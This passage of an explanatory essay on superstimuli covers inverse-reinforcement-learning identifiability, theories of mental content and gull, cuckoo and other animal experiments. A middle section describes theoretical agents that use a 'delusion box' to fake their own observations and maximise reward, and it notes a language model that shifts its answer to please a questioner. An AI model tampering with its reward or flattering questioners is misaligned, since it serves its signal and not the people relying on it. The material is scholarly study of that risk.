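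Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of behaviour, a slightly wrong assumption about what actions lead to, or about how heavily the agent discounts the future, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. They also found that the remaining ambiguity is harmless while the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where the agent was observed, but that nothing guarantees the inferred reward will carry over to a new environment. A superstimulus is designed to put the system in a new situation, so someone could have a perfect account of how chicks treat real bills and still be unable to say what the chicks want from a rod.

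### Values and errors of planning

Real agents are not optimal, and people depart from optimality in systematic ways. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs, so in the chick's case it would include the detector. A planner p applied to a reward function R produces a policy π, written p(R) = π. The observer knows π, which specifies what the agent would do in every possible situation, and has to find p and R.

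Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in all of them.

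A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and they find three absurdly simple pairs that fit any policy. Applied to the chick, they are these:

- The chick values nothing, and its planner produces pecking regardless.
- The chick values each thing it does at the moment it does it, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
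- The chick dislikes each thing it does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any account of the chick must contain enough information to generate its behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. These three pairs consist of that description plus a few lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. A sensible account would have to be longer, because it also specifies how far the chick falls short of its goals and in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is short.

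They also point out that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish an agent's values from their exact opposite. Given any account of an agent, we can reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that reverses the signs back before it starts. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer.

The first of the absurd pairs looks much like the response-only reading, and for a newly hatched chick it may not be absurd. The second is an extreme form of the feature reading. So the theorem shows that people who choose between readings rely on something other than behaviour and simplicity, not that any particular reading is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises normative assumptions. They include assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and people must share many of them, since we often agree about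 what someone else wants and where they went wrong. In the two-chick example, the premises were that beliefs respond to missing food and that tastes stay fairly stable over six bouts of pecking. Both are reasonable assumptions about many animals, but someone who denied them could fit the red-seeking account to any result in the table.

Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he does hold them. Both explanations fit her call, though they attribute opposite values to her. If we could read the procedure she follows,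 we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. We would then know whether she wants to win or lose, provided the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is one. Researchers who study the inside of a neural network have no labels and must first establish what each quantity stands for.

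### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers met a similar problem when asking what a mental state is about. Their favourite example is the frog, which will snap at a pellet moving past it. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve of frogs while moving objects in front of the eye. They reported that a frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, but will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one.

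One group of fibres, called net convexity detectors, responds to small objects with curved or pointed edges. A dark square wider than the area that a fibre covers produced no response when it entered edge first, but a good response when it entered corner first. The fibres responded most to moving objects about half as wide as that area, and more to jerky movement than to smooth movement. A pattern of dots moving as a whole had little effect, but a single dot moving against the pattern had as much effect as a dot on its own. A small dark object moving jerkily against a still background is often an insect, but an experimenter's pellet can fit this description better than many insects do.

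Whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet depends on what its mental state represents. The simplest theory, that a mental state represents whatever causes it, fails because it can't account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, the person's mental state would represent "cat or crumpled paper", so the person would be right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Likewise, the chick's mental state would represent "bill or rod" as soon as a rod had triggered it, so no superstimulus could ever fool anything.

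Many philosophers use natural selection to decide which causes of a response count as the wrong ones. Fodor objected that selection cannot distinguish between descriptions that always applied together. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things around ancestral frogs were flies, a mechanism for catching flies and one for catching small, dark, moving things would have done equally well. The usual answer is that only selected effects count. The heart spread because it pumps blood, not because it makes a thumping sound. But Karen Neander pointed out that this answer does not settle the frog's case, because the frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things. Both the prey's appearance and its food value helped the mechanism spread.

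Millikan and Neander disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. On Millikan's theory, which Cofnas applied to the magnetic bacteria, the meaning of the frog's inner state depends on the prey-catching system that uses it. That system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state means "frog food" and the frog is mistaken. On Neander's theory, the meaning depends on what the detector evolved to respond to. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutrition, so it cannot have evolved to respond to it. The state means something like "small, dark and moving", and the frog has seen the pellet correctly. Frogs can still make mistakes on this view, as when a frog with damage to part of its brain tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

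Neander's answer still refers to evolutionary history, but it has a practical advantage because it limits what a detector can represent to properties that affect the detector today. Experiments can identify these properties, as those of Lettvin and colleagues did. Millikan's answer allows a state to represent properties that make no difference to the detector, and critics say that this makes the state's content too specific. Frogs did not benefit from eating infected flies, or from snapping when a crow stood nearby, so on Millikan's answer the state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow about".

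But Neander's answer concerns perception, and it does not follow that the frog values small, dark, moving things. A frog could see the pellet accurately as small, dark and moving, expect things like that to be food, and want the food. In the formula, the mistake would then come between the detector's first stages and its estimate of z. A superstimulus for the detector therefore shows only what the detector represents, not what the animal wants.

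Paul Pietroski devised a story to show that behaviour supports attributing simple contents, as Neander does. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state when they see red means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would happily walk over to it, which suggests that they simply like red.

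The flag is a superstimulus test with the usual weakness, because kimu that took red as a sign of safety would walk over to it too. The two kinds of kimu would behave differently only if they could recognise snorf by some other means. Then those that wanted safety would stay away, while those that liked red would at least hesitate. In Pietroski's story the kimu may know nothing about snorf. That makes it hard to credit them with a wish to avoid snorf, but it also means that the flag test can't show that they lack one.

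### An agent that can choose its own inputs

In the cases so far, the animal did not know what the stimulus was. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents that do know. They gave idealised agents, too powerful for any real computer to run, a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses and can replace any observation with another. The agent writes the box's program, and by the time it has to choose, it has explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

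An agent that values its reward signal will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose it expects an average reward of r̄ per step from ordinary activity, where the maximum is 1, and assigns probability P to the box existing. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, since the box can deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), assuming the maximum reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

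Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would do the same. One, whose goal is defined by what it observes, programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. The other, which tries to predict its observations, programs the box to make them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box regularly, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Most of this is informal argument rather than proof.

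The box is a kind of superstimulus, but an agent that uses it to raise its reward is not making an error. The agent can leave its other observations untouched and know that the outside world has not improved. In terms of the formula, its V applies to the inputs x rather than to the states z they normally indicate. Someone could try to correct a fooled chick by showing it what the rod is, but the same approach would not help with this agent, because it already knows what the box is.

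Bill Hibbard replied that agents need not be built this way. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), the agent first learns a model of its environment from what it has done and observed, then calculates value from the states in that model. The calculation sums the values of possible histories of the environment, each weighted by its probability, so it has the same form as the formula above. People appear to do something similar. When Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, he cares about how they are, not whether he can see them. When he watches a film, he does not revise his beliefs about the real world.

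In an example from Hibbard, the environment has three on-off variables, and the agent can see two of them. It scores a point whenever its action matches the third, which it can infer from the other two. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but it doesn't, because that would lower its expected score. One of the variables breaks its usual pattern 1 per cent of the time, so without real observations the agent would estimate the hidden variable less accurately.

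This shows that an agent can decline the box, but Hibbard notes that two examples do not prove it for agents in general. In a fully predictable environment, for instance, an agent that had learned an accurate model would have no further use for observation. The designer also has to describe the valued states before the agent has learned its model, in a way that will match something in that model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) adds that valuing states does not guarantee that an agent will decline the box, because the state of the world includes the state of the agent's own sensors. The paper defines an agent whose value depends only on the state of the world but which prefers to be deluded, because its value is highest in states where a delusion fixes its reward at 1.

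Even an agent that values states of the world, and would never touch the delusion box, can make ordinary mistakes about what it perceives, such as taking a rod for a bird's bill. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and trying to dry his hair with it.

### Three tests and how each can mislead

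An experimenter with a real superstimulus has three practical ways to learn more than the strength of the response shows. One is the convergence test, which checks whether other measures change along with the one the stimulus was optimised for. If a researcher has designed a rod to increase pecking, chicks might also approach it, call to it or settle down beside it. If they do, that is evidence against a quirk confined to pecking.

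A rise in several measures of a chick's response to a rod is poor evidence that the chick values the rod, because an early perceptual error can raise them all. Suppose that pecking, approaching and calling all depend on the chick's estimate that a parent is present, with strengths of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 when it is certain. If the rod raises the estimate from 0.7 to 0.9, pecking rises from 0.70 to 0.90, approaching from 0.42 to 0.54 and calling from 0.21 to 0.27. Each rises by 29 per cent, although the chick is wrong about the parent throughout. More measures would not help, since they would all depend on the same mistaken estimate. The same can happen in a neural network whose outputs all depend on the same early layers. A more useful measure would be based on a different source of information, such as taste in an animal, or a separately trained network that is unlikely to share the error.

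Disagreement between measures also has to be interpreted carefully. The gull chicks were nearly silent at the rod, so the measures did not converge, but this counts against the fooled-detector reading only if that reading predicts that the chicks would take the rod for a parent rather than for food. An experimenter has to decide beforehand which measures should rise under each account.

The correction test checks whether the response fades once the system learns what the stimulus really is. The first table uses this test with the fooled chick, which lost interest after a few bouts without food. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a version for Alice, whose aims would become clear if we saw her play when she knew Bob's cards. If a response fades with the right information, but not with equal exposure without it, that is good evidence that the system was pursuing something other than the stimulus.

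A response that persists is much less informative. People who have measured the lines in a visual illusion still see one as longer than the other, and an inborn detector may likewise be unaffected by what the rest of the animal has learned. A response that fades can also mislead, because unrewarded responses weaken through conditioning, as noted above, and a language model told that an image is only noise may change its answer to match what the questioner seems to expect.

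The pursuit test checks whether a system that is free to choose will seek the stimulus despite hardship or sacrifice. A chick that only pecks when someone holds a rod in front of it may be showing only a reflex. A reflex is a less likely explanation if the chick crosses a cold floor or gives up a meal to reach the rod. But a fooled chick would also cross the floor, and so would the kimu that took red for safety. The amount of hardship or sacrifice a system will accept measures r(x), which mixes P and V together just as the rate of pecking did. A system may also fail to pursue something it values because it has not learned how to get it.

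Pursuit is stronger evidence of a system's objectives when it comes after correction. The delusion box is an example, because the agent knows what the box does and still chooses it over everything it could do in the world. The next table gives the result each kind of system should produce, assuming the experimenter has ruled out boredom and conditioning.

| Kind of system | Other measures rise too | Response fades after correction | Pays to get the stimulus | Still pays after correction |
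|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the feature itself | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fooled, and able to learn | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fooled, and unable to learn | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a fixed response only | Seldom | No | No | No |

A system that values the feature and a system that is fooled by the stimulus and cannot learn what it really is give almost the same results. Continued pursuit after correction is evidence of value only if the system learned from the correction, and the experimenter needs independent evidence that it did. An animal might show this by using the information for another purpose, such as going elsewhere for food while still pecking at the rod. In a neural network, researchers can look for the corrected information in the later layers and check whether it affects the choice. Without such evidence, researchers cannot use the tests to determine whether the system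 values the feature or is making a mistake it cannot correct.

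## Experiments with exaggerated models on animals

The adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of its lower half, and chicks peck at the patch when they beg. Tinbergen describes a test, published in 1937, in which the biologist Goethe showed two young chicks a stuffed gull's head with a normal bill and another with the red patch painted yellow. The chicks pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second. Tinbergen thought this proved the patch's effect beyond doubt, but suggested trying other colours and positions, which he did in 1947 with cardboard heads.

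### The red patch and the black one

In 1948, Tinbergen reported in a Dutch journal that the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later attributed this result to the experiment's design. He had shown the red-patched head more often than any other, so the chicks might have lost interest in it, and he adjusted the figures to allow for this. His later accounts departed further from the data, and he eventually described an experiment he had never run, in which he had shown all the heads equally often.

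The drift was discovered because Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate compared the sheets with the published versions, and that students on his course then proposed repeating the work. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of the original heads. The head with the red patch did not come first when they showed it more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, but it did when they showed every head equally often, and the other heads kept their order. The extra showings had disproportionately reduced the chicks' interest in red, so Tinbergen's adjustment was roughly right.

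Some popular accounts are too dismissive of Tinbergen's study, and others credit it with too much. A news story in *Nature*, quoted in the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009), likened the study to an anecdote that grew "slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story". That is a fair description of the retellings, but the replication also bore out Tinbergen's guess about red. Macmillan's textbook caption *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern* credits Tinbergen with showing that the red dot is the critical component, although a black dot did better in the data he collected.

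The chicks' loss of interest in red fits the fooled-detector reading. If a chick takes the patch as a sign of food, it has the most chances to learn that no food comes with the head it sees most often. But habituation, the fading of a response to anything repeated, would produce the same decline. Without a control group fed at the red patch, the result mainly shows that an animal's ranking of stimuli depends partly on how often it has seen each one.

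### The striped rod and the shape of the bill

In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. The chicks pecked more at a long, narrow bill than at a normal one, and responded most strongly to a striped rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically.

They proposed that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below. From that angle the bill looks narrow and its red patch looks long and thin, so the rod might exaggerate what the chick is born ready to peck at. They thought the white stripes helped by adding contrast.

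Chicks of other gull species responded differently to bill shape. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, showed chicks cardboard heads for a minute each. Nine chicks averaged 26.8 pecks at a normally shaped bill and 20.7 at a very long, thin one. With so few chicks the difference could be chance, but nothing suggests that the long bill was a superstimulus for them. Hailman adds that black-headed gull chicks did not prefer it either. In another series, ten laughing gull chicks averaged 19.2 pecks at a complete head, 7.1 at a bill without a head and 1.1 at a head without a bill. Herring gull chicks, by contrast, had pecked as much whether or not the model had a head.

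Ten Cate's herring gull chicks distinguished between heads that differed only in the patch. Hailman's laughing gull chicks pecked at a detailed model of their own species 23.3 times a minute, but at a model herring gull only 5.9 times. The Swedish Museum of Natural History's *The herring gull* therefore overstates the chicks' indifference when it states that a chick pecks "just as eagerly" at anything resembling its parent's head and beak.

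### Taking the rod apart

Ross-Smith tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation on lesser black-backed gulls, close relatives of the herring gull that share its red patch. The 31 chicks tested had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. They saw three models for 30 seconds each: the striped rod, a card head in profile, and a card head as it would look from below, with the red patch stretched into a narrow mark. The chicks averaged 21.74 pecks at the rod, 17.13 at the profile and 16.23 at the view from below.

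If the rod worked by exaggerating the view from below, that view should have done better than the profile. It did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanation had other weaknesses too. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that chicks saw the bill from this angle only at their first feed, yet the response to the rod persists in older chicks, and in Ross-Smith's chicks it grew stronger with age. Ross-Smith also cites reports of supernormal pecking in species whose adults have no red patch. The chicks did aim better at the red mark when they saw it from below, which slightly favours the explanation. They missed the mark with 11 per cent of their pecks, against 19 per cent for the profile.

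Two further experiments, with 22 incubator-hatched chicks each, tested the effect of each of the rod's features. In the first, Ross-Smith added one feature at a time to the card head. In the second, each altered head had three of the four features. Both experiments also included the plain head and the complete rod. The table gives the average number of pecks in 30 seconds.

| Feature | Head with only this feature added | Head with the other three added |
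|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.09 | 14.05 |
| Red bill | 13.94 | 17.64 |
| Extra length | 11.05 | 18.86 |
| Thinness | 10.50 | 22.27 |
| *Plain head, for comparison* | 10.41 | 20.09 |
| *Complete rod, for comparison* | 20.91 | 21.95 |

The stripes mattered most in both experiments. In a separate trial, Ross-Smith offered ten chicks a choice between a plain red strip and one with three white stripes, each 3 millimetres wide. The chicks averaged 1.4 pecks at the plain strip and 16.3 at the striped one. No large white-headed gull has white stripes on its bill, so the rod's most effective feature does not exaggerate anything on the parent, and calling the rod a "super-bill" is misleading.

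In the first experiment, the effects of the features seemed to add up. The four separate gains over the plain head total about 10.95 pecks, close to the rod's gain of 10.50. Ethologists call this heterogeneous summation. It fits the response-only reading, in which each feature raises the pecking rate without the chick recognising any object. But a detector that treated each feature as a separate clue to food could produce the same pattern.

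The results of the second experiment did not fit the summation rule. Under that rule, a long, thin, red bill without stripes should have drawn about four more pecks than the plain head, but it drew six fewer. The plain head received almost twice as many pecks as before, and the difference between it and the rod was no longer statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that a run of highly attractive models had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. This is plausible, and would mean that the response to a model depends on what else the chick has just seen.

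The size of the supernormal effect varied accordingly. In the four experiments that compared the rod with a plain card head, the rod received 9, 27, 46 and 101 per cent more pecks. The rod's score stayed between about 21 and 22 pecks, while the head's ranged from 10 to 20. The chicks may have been pecking at the rod nearly as fast as they could. These figures do not show how the rod would fare against a living parent, which moves, calls and brings food.

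Exaggerating the rod's thinness increased the chicks' pecking only up to a point. In a test of rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick, pecking peaked at about 18.6 pecks for rods of 3 to 4.5 millimetres, and fell to 13.3 for the thinnest rod and 15.7 for the thickest. This preference differs from preferences for intensity, which the overlap model predicts are open-ended.

### Whether the rod looks like food

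The main alternative to Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation is that the rod resembles food. Gulls that normally eat almost anything often switch to soft prey, such as worms and small fish, when they have young chicks. On the island where Ross-Smith worked, parents often regurgitated reddish, segmented ragworms. A chick that pecked at such things immediately would get more food than its siblings, so selection could have favoured chicks that readily pecked at thin, red, striped objects.

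Ross-Smith offered more than 60 chicks three choices: plain chicken or chicken striped with red food colouring, smooth pasta or ridged pasta, and plain chicken or earthworm. The chicks aimed 119 of 180 first pecks at the striped or segmented item. They preferred the ridged pasta too, although its stripes came only from its texture. The chicks came from nests, so some may already have eaten worms, but Ross-Smith thought this unlikely because they looked newly hatched.

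Other results fit the food account less well. Thin shapes had little appeal in themselves. Only 16 of 34 chicks ate a piece of spaghetti, while 32 ate the much thicker macaroni. Fixing a small card shape to the tip of a model's bill drew pecks away from the red patch but did not increase the total. Hailman's laughing gulls seemed frightened of a model with white "food" in its bill and often tried to hide from it. But neither kind of imitation food looked much like a worm, so these failures are weak evidence against the account.

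According to the by-product account, which Ross-Smith takes from the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, the rod happens to excite the chick's nervous system strongly, and selection never favoured the response. This account remained possible because the food experiments could not distinguish it from the competing explanation. If a chick's visual system happened to respond strongly to stripes, the chick would peck at striped chicken as readily as at a striped rod, whatever its ancestors ate.

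Comparing species is one way to test such explanations. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, Quine and Cullen (1964) tested tern chicks alongside herring gull chicks. They argued that the appeal of movement reflects the general efficiency of the eye, while the terns' strong response to blue could be an adaptation to feeding. To apply the same reasoning to stripes, researchers would need to test a gull species whose chicks have long eaten mostly unstriped food. If those chicks also preferred striped rods, that would be evidence against the food explanation.

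The choice between these accounts affects which reading is most plausible. If the chick takes the rod for a worm, its detector has been fooled. If the response is a by-product, the chick need not take the rod for anything, and the response-only reading is the simplest. The food account doesn't exclude the feature reading, though, because selection could have made chicks like stripes for their own sake if striped things were usually edible. Pietroski's imaginary kimu evolved their taste for red in the same way, because enjoying it made them safer.

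### What a second response adds

In a 1981 study of ring-billed gulls, Conover and Miller noticed that chicks call at model heads but peck vigorously at rods in near silence. The silence suggests that the chicks were treating the rod as food, which pecking rates alone could not show because chicks peck both to beg and to eat. But the silence also fits the response-only reading, since stripes might trigger pecking and a head might trigger calling without the chick recognizing either one. Observing whether chicks try to swallow a piece of the rod, and keep trying after they have tasted it, would help to decide between the two readings.

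*Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found that chicks pecked more at a dummy head with a larger red patch, but that the effect of patch size on their calls depended on hatching order. Researchers who compare pecking and calling therefore need to test the same chicks with both kinds of model, or at least chicks with the same place in the hatching order.

In another experiment, Ross-Smith offered 64 chicks three foods: discs of chicken about the size of the parent's red patch, narrow strips of chicken, and pieces of earthworm. The experiment measured eating as well as pecking, and the foods ranked differently on the two measures. The discs received 42 per cent of the pecks, the worms 34 and the strips 24. But the chicks ate 71 per cent of the worms they pecked and only 39 per cent of the discs. The 19 chicks that ate most pecked mainly at worms, while those that ate less pecked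 mainly at discs.

The results are better explained if the discs drew begging and the worms drew feeding than if the chicks preferred discs, as peck counts alone would suggest. Hunger may have determined which mattered more, but this is a guess because Ross-Smith did not measure it. A chick that pecks at one thing and swallows another is hard to describe with a single response function. The response-only reading would need at least two, and an account of what switches the chick between them.

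Delius and Thompson (1970), in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, tested chicks outside the feeding situation. They put chicks aged one to three days in a small arena with a lit red panel and a lit green one, and recorded which panel each chick approached. The chicks approached red in 69 to 81 per cent of trials in one experiment and 58 to 65 per cent in a second, depending on the brightness of the red panel. They usually settled down facing the panel they had chosen or leaned against it.

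A chick that walks to a red light and settles beside it seems to like red, so this result favours the feature reading more than any other gull result does. It is also hard to reconcile with Tinbergen's view that each releasing mechanism serves only one reaction, because the same preference appeared in begging and in approach. But Delius and Thompson proposed a simpler cause, in which the bird's visual system amplifies signals from its red-sensitive cells more than signals from its green-sensitive ones. Such an early bias would increase both responses without the chick valuing red. They could not say how the preference helped a chick outside begging, since the parent's patch is hard to see from a distance.

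### What chicks learn from their parents

Chicks become more selective within days. When Ross-Smith tested chicks that their parents had begun to rear, the younger ones responded well to flat card heads. Older chicks, with age estimated from weight, pecked less at the card and more at solid models and real heads. Experience with a parent could explain this, because the chick encounters a parent's head that brings food and many other objects that do not. If so, the response-only reading fits a chick newly hatched in an incubator better than one that its parents have begun to feed.

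Parents also affect how strongly chicks respond. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* moved chicks between nests so that each was reared by a foster mother. Chicks pecked more if their foster mother had a large red patch, so the differences in their response cannot be wholly inborn.

This learning does not seem to have reduced pecking at the rod, at least at first. In the experiment on thickness, which also used chicks from nests, heavier chicks pecked at the rods as much as lighter ones did. If chicks took the rod for a bill, a few meals from a real bill should have made them peck at the rod less. The result fits better with chicks taking the rod for food, because encountering real worms would not teach them that a striped red rod is inedible. However, weight is only a rough guide to experience, and nobody recorded what these chicks had eaten.

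### Eggs, wings and painted beaks

Adult birds also respond to exaggerated models, even though they have had far longer to learn what the real thing is like. According to Tinbergen, many ground-nesting birds will sit on almost any rounded object, within a wide range of sizes and colours. His pupil Gerard Baerends studied which eggs a gull would roll back into its nest for much of the 1950s and 1960s. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns, as well as giant, square and glass ones, which Baerends and his students took to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Ross-Smith cites Baerends and Drent's 1982 work as evidence that herring gulls respond supernormally to particular egg sizes and colours, and lists similar findings for greylag geese, oystercatchers and pied flycatchers.

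A gull that has sat on its own clutch has seen and felt ordinary eggs, so inexperience is a poor explanation for its choice of a giant one. Rolling an egg back also takes some effort, which makes the choice a weak form of the pursuit test. But the gull may be applying a rule that works for real eggs to a case where it fails. Larger eggs contain more yolk and produce chicks in better condition, so a bird that wanted healthy chicks would do well to favour the larger of two real eggs. In that case, the gull is mistaken about what the giant egg contains. The gull could equally just prefer to sit on large things. If it stopped preferring the giant egg once it had other evidence that the egg was dead, that would support the explanation that it was mistaken.

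A female silver-washed fritillary butterfly's wings flash as she flies, and Magnus reported in 1958 that males responded more strongly when he raised the frequency of the flashes above the natural one. The response-only reading easily explains this, because faster flashes may just stimulate the male's visual system more often. But the male may equally be mistaking the flicker for a female, and the strength of his response cannot show which explanation is true. His behaviour on reaching the source would be more informative. If he lost interest in a flickering object once he could smell or touch it, he would have been looking for something other than flicker.

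A male stickleback leads egg-carrying females to his nest and fights other males. Tinbergen could make a male lead by holding a crude model head up, and make him fight by holding the same model head down. Males also courted a rough dummy with a swollen belly but mostly ignored a real dead stickleback with a flat one. Since a male's response to the model changed with its angle, it makes little sense to say that he valued the model itself. Either he used the angle to identify which kind of fish he was facing, or the angle triggered the behaviour directly.

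A better test of whether an animal is mistaken comes from shell parakeets, now usually called budgerigars. Males have a blue patch of skin above the beak and females a brown one. In experiments Cinat-Tomson published in 1926, males attacked females whose patch was painted blue and courted males whose patch was painted brown. Yet as soon as a bird heard its own mate's voice, it recognised the mate whatever the colour of the patch. Better information overrode the colour, as the fooled-detector reading predicts and the feature reading does not. However, a painted patch is a disguise, not a superstimulus, and the correction came through a voice the bird already knew. There is no equivalent test for the chick and the rod, because a day-old chick knows so little that an experimenter has few ways to show it what the rod is.

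## How other species exploit animal perception

Natural selection can also produce superstimuli when one species exploits another's responses. Cuckoo chicks need foster parents to feed them, and some orchids need male insects to carry their pollen. An inherited change that makes the cuckoo's call or the orchid's scent more effective tends to spread, because the cuckoos or orchids that have it leave more offspring. Over many generations, this amounts to a search over the other animal's response function. The search depends only on how strongly the target responds, not on why, as is also true of gradient ascent on an image or a policy learning what a reward model overrates.

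Natural selection produces effective stimuli far more slowly than laboratory experiments do, through small changes from one generation to the next. An experimenter can paint a cardboard head any colour, but a parasitic chick can display only what its skin, feathers and voice can produce. Selection also favours the exploiter's survival rather than the strength of the response, so it may stop well short of the strongest response available. The exploited species evolves too, which changes how it responds to stimuli while the exploiter is still adapting.

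### The cuckoo's begging call

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. A few hours after hatching, still naked and blind, the chick pushes the host's eggs and young out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks as it grows to six times their weight. Biologists long suspected that the chick's size or bright red mouth acted as a superstimulus.

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, studied reed warblers, a common host of cuckoos. Warbler parents adjust their feeding to both the gapes (open mouths) they see and the calls they hear, which together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. A cuckoo chick has only one gape, so it is a weaker visual stimulus than a brood of warblers, but it compensates by calling very fast. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3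 times a second, a whole brood 3.6 times, and a lone cuckoo 5.6 times. With this call, the cuckoo gets about as much food as a warbler brood.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes experiments that separated the effect of a cuckoo chick's call from that of its size. Researchers replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick, and the warblers fed it less than they would a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played cuckoo calls, the warblers fed the substitute as much as they would a cuckoo. Playing the calls of a warbler brood had the same effect, so there is no need to assume that warblers prefer cuckoo calls.

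The cuckoo's exaggerated call draws an ordinary total response. Suppose feeding rose in proportion to the number of gapes and to the call rate. If four gapes with 3.6 calls a second brought as much food as one gape with 5.6, the two extra calls a second would make up for the three missing gapes. This arithmetic is rough because a cuckoo's gape is larger than a warbler's, but it illustrates how an exploiter can get an ordinary level of response with a new combination of signals.

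The hosts could do more, since they work harder when researchers enlarge their broods. Davies suggests that a cuckoo might gain little by making them work harder, because it would then depend on a feeding rate that the hosts have not evolved to sustain. A signal that evolved to exploit a receiver therefore may not produce the strongest response the receiver can give.

Tests of the cuckoo chick's red mouth went against the idea that it is a superstimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. Parents gave these nestlings no more food than their nestmates, and colouring whole broods of reed warblers made no difference either. However, Grim and Honza (2001), in *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?*, found that reed warblers brought more food to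 a cuckoo than to a single warbler chick of the same size. The cuckoo therefore counts as a superstimulus only when compared with a single chick, because it does not get more food than a whole brood.

In a 2016 interview for *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (Sridhar 2017), Kilner still thought the main conclusions were correct. However, the team could not determine whether parents supply exactly the food their chicks demand, because its equation relating need to begging and its equation relating begging to feeding used units that could not be combined. Without a link between the two equations, it is hard to tell whether a warbler is trying to meet its chicks' needs or simply responding to calls and gapes.

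Cuckoo begging calls do not make every bird feed more. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely use them as hosts. Over three seasons, they filmed parents at up to 93 nests during an hour each of silence, calls from swallow nestlings and calls from cuckoo nestlings raised by reed warblers, the usual local hosts. Both parents fed less often during the cuckoo calls than during the swallow calls or silence, although the researchers had expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding.

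The silent hour always came first, and the cuckoo recordings were about 3.5 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the cuckoo calls were clearly not a superstimulus for swallows. Tian and colleagues also cite an experiment in which common cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, a North American species that this cuckoo does not parasitise. A signal tuned to one species' responses may or may not work on another species, depending on how much their responses overlap.

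### Feeding a wing

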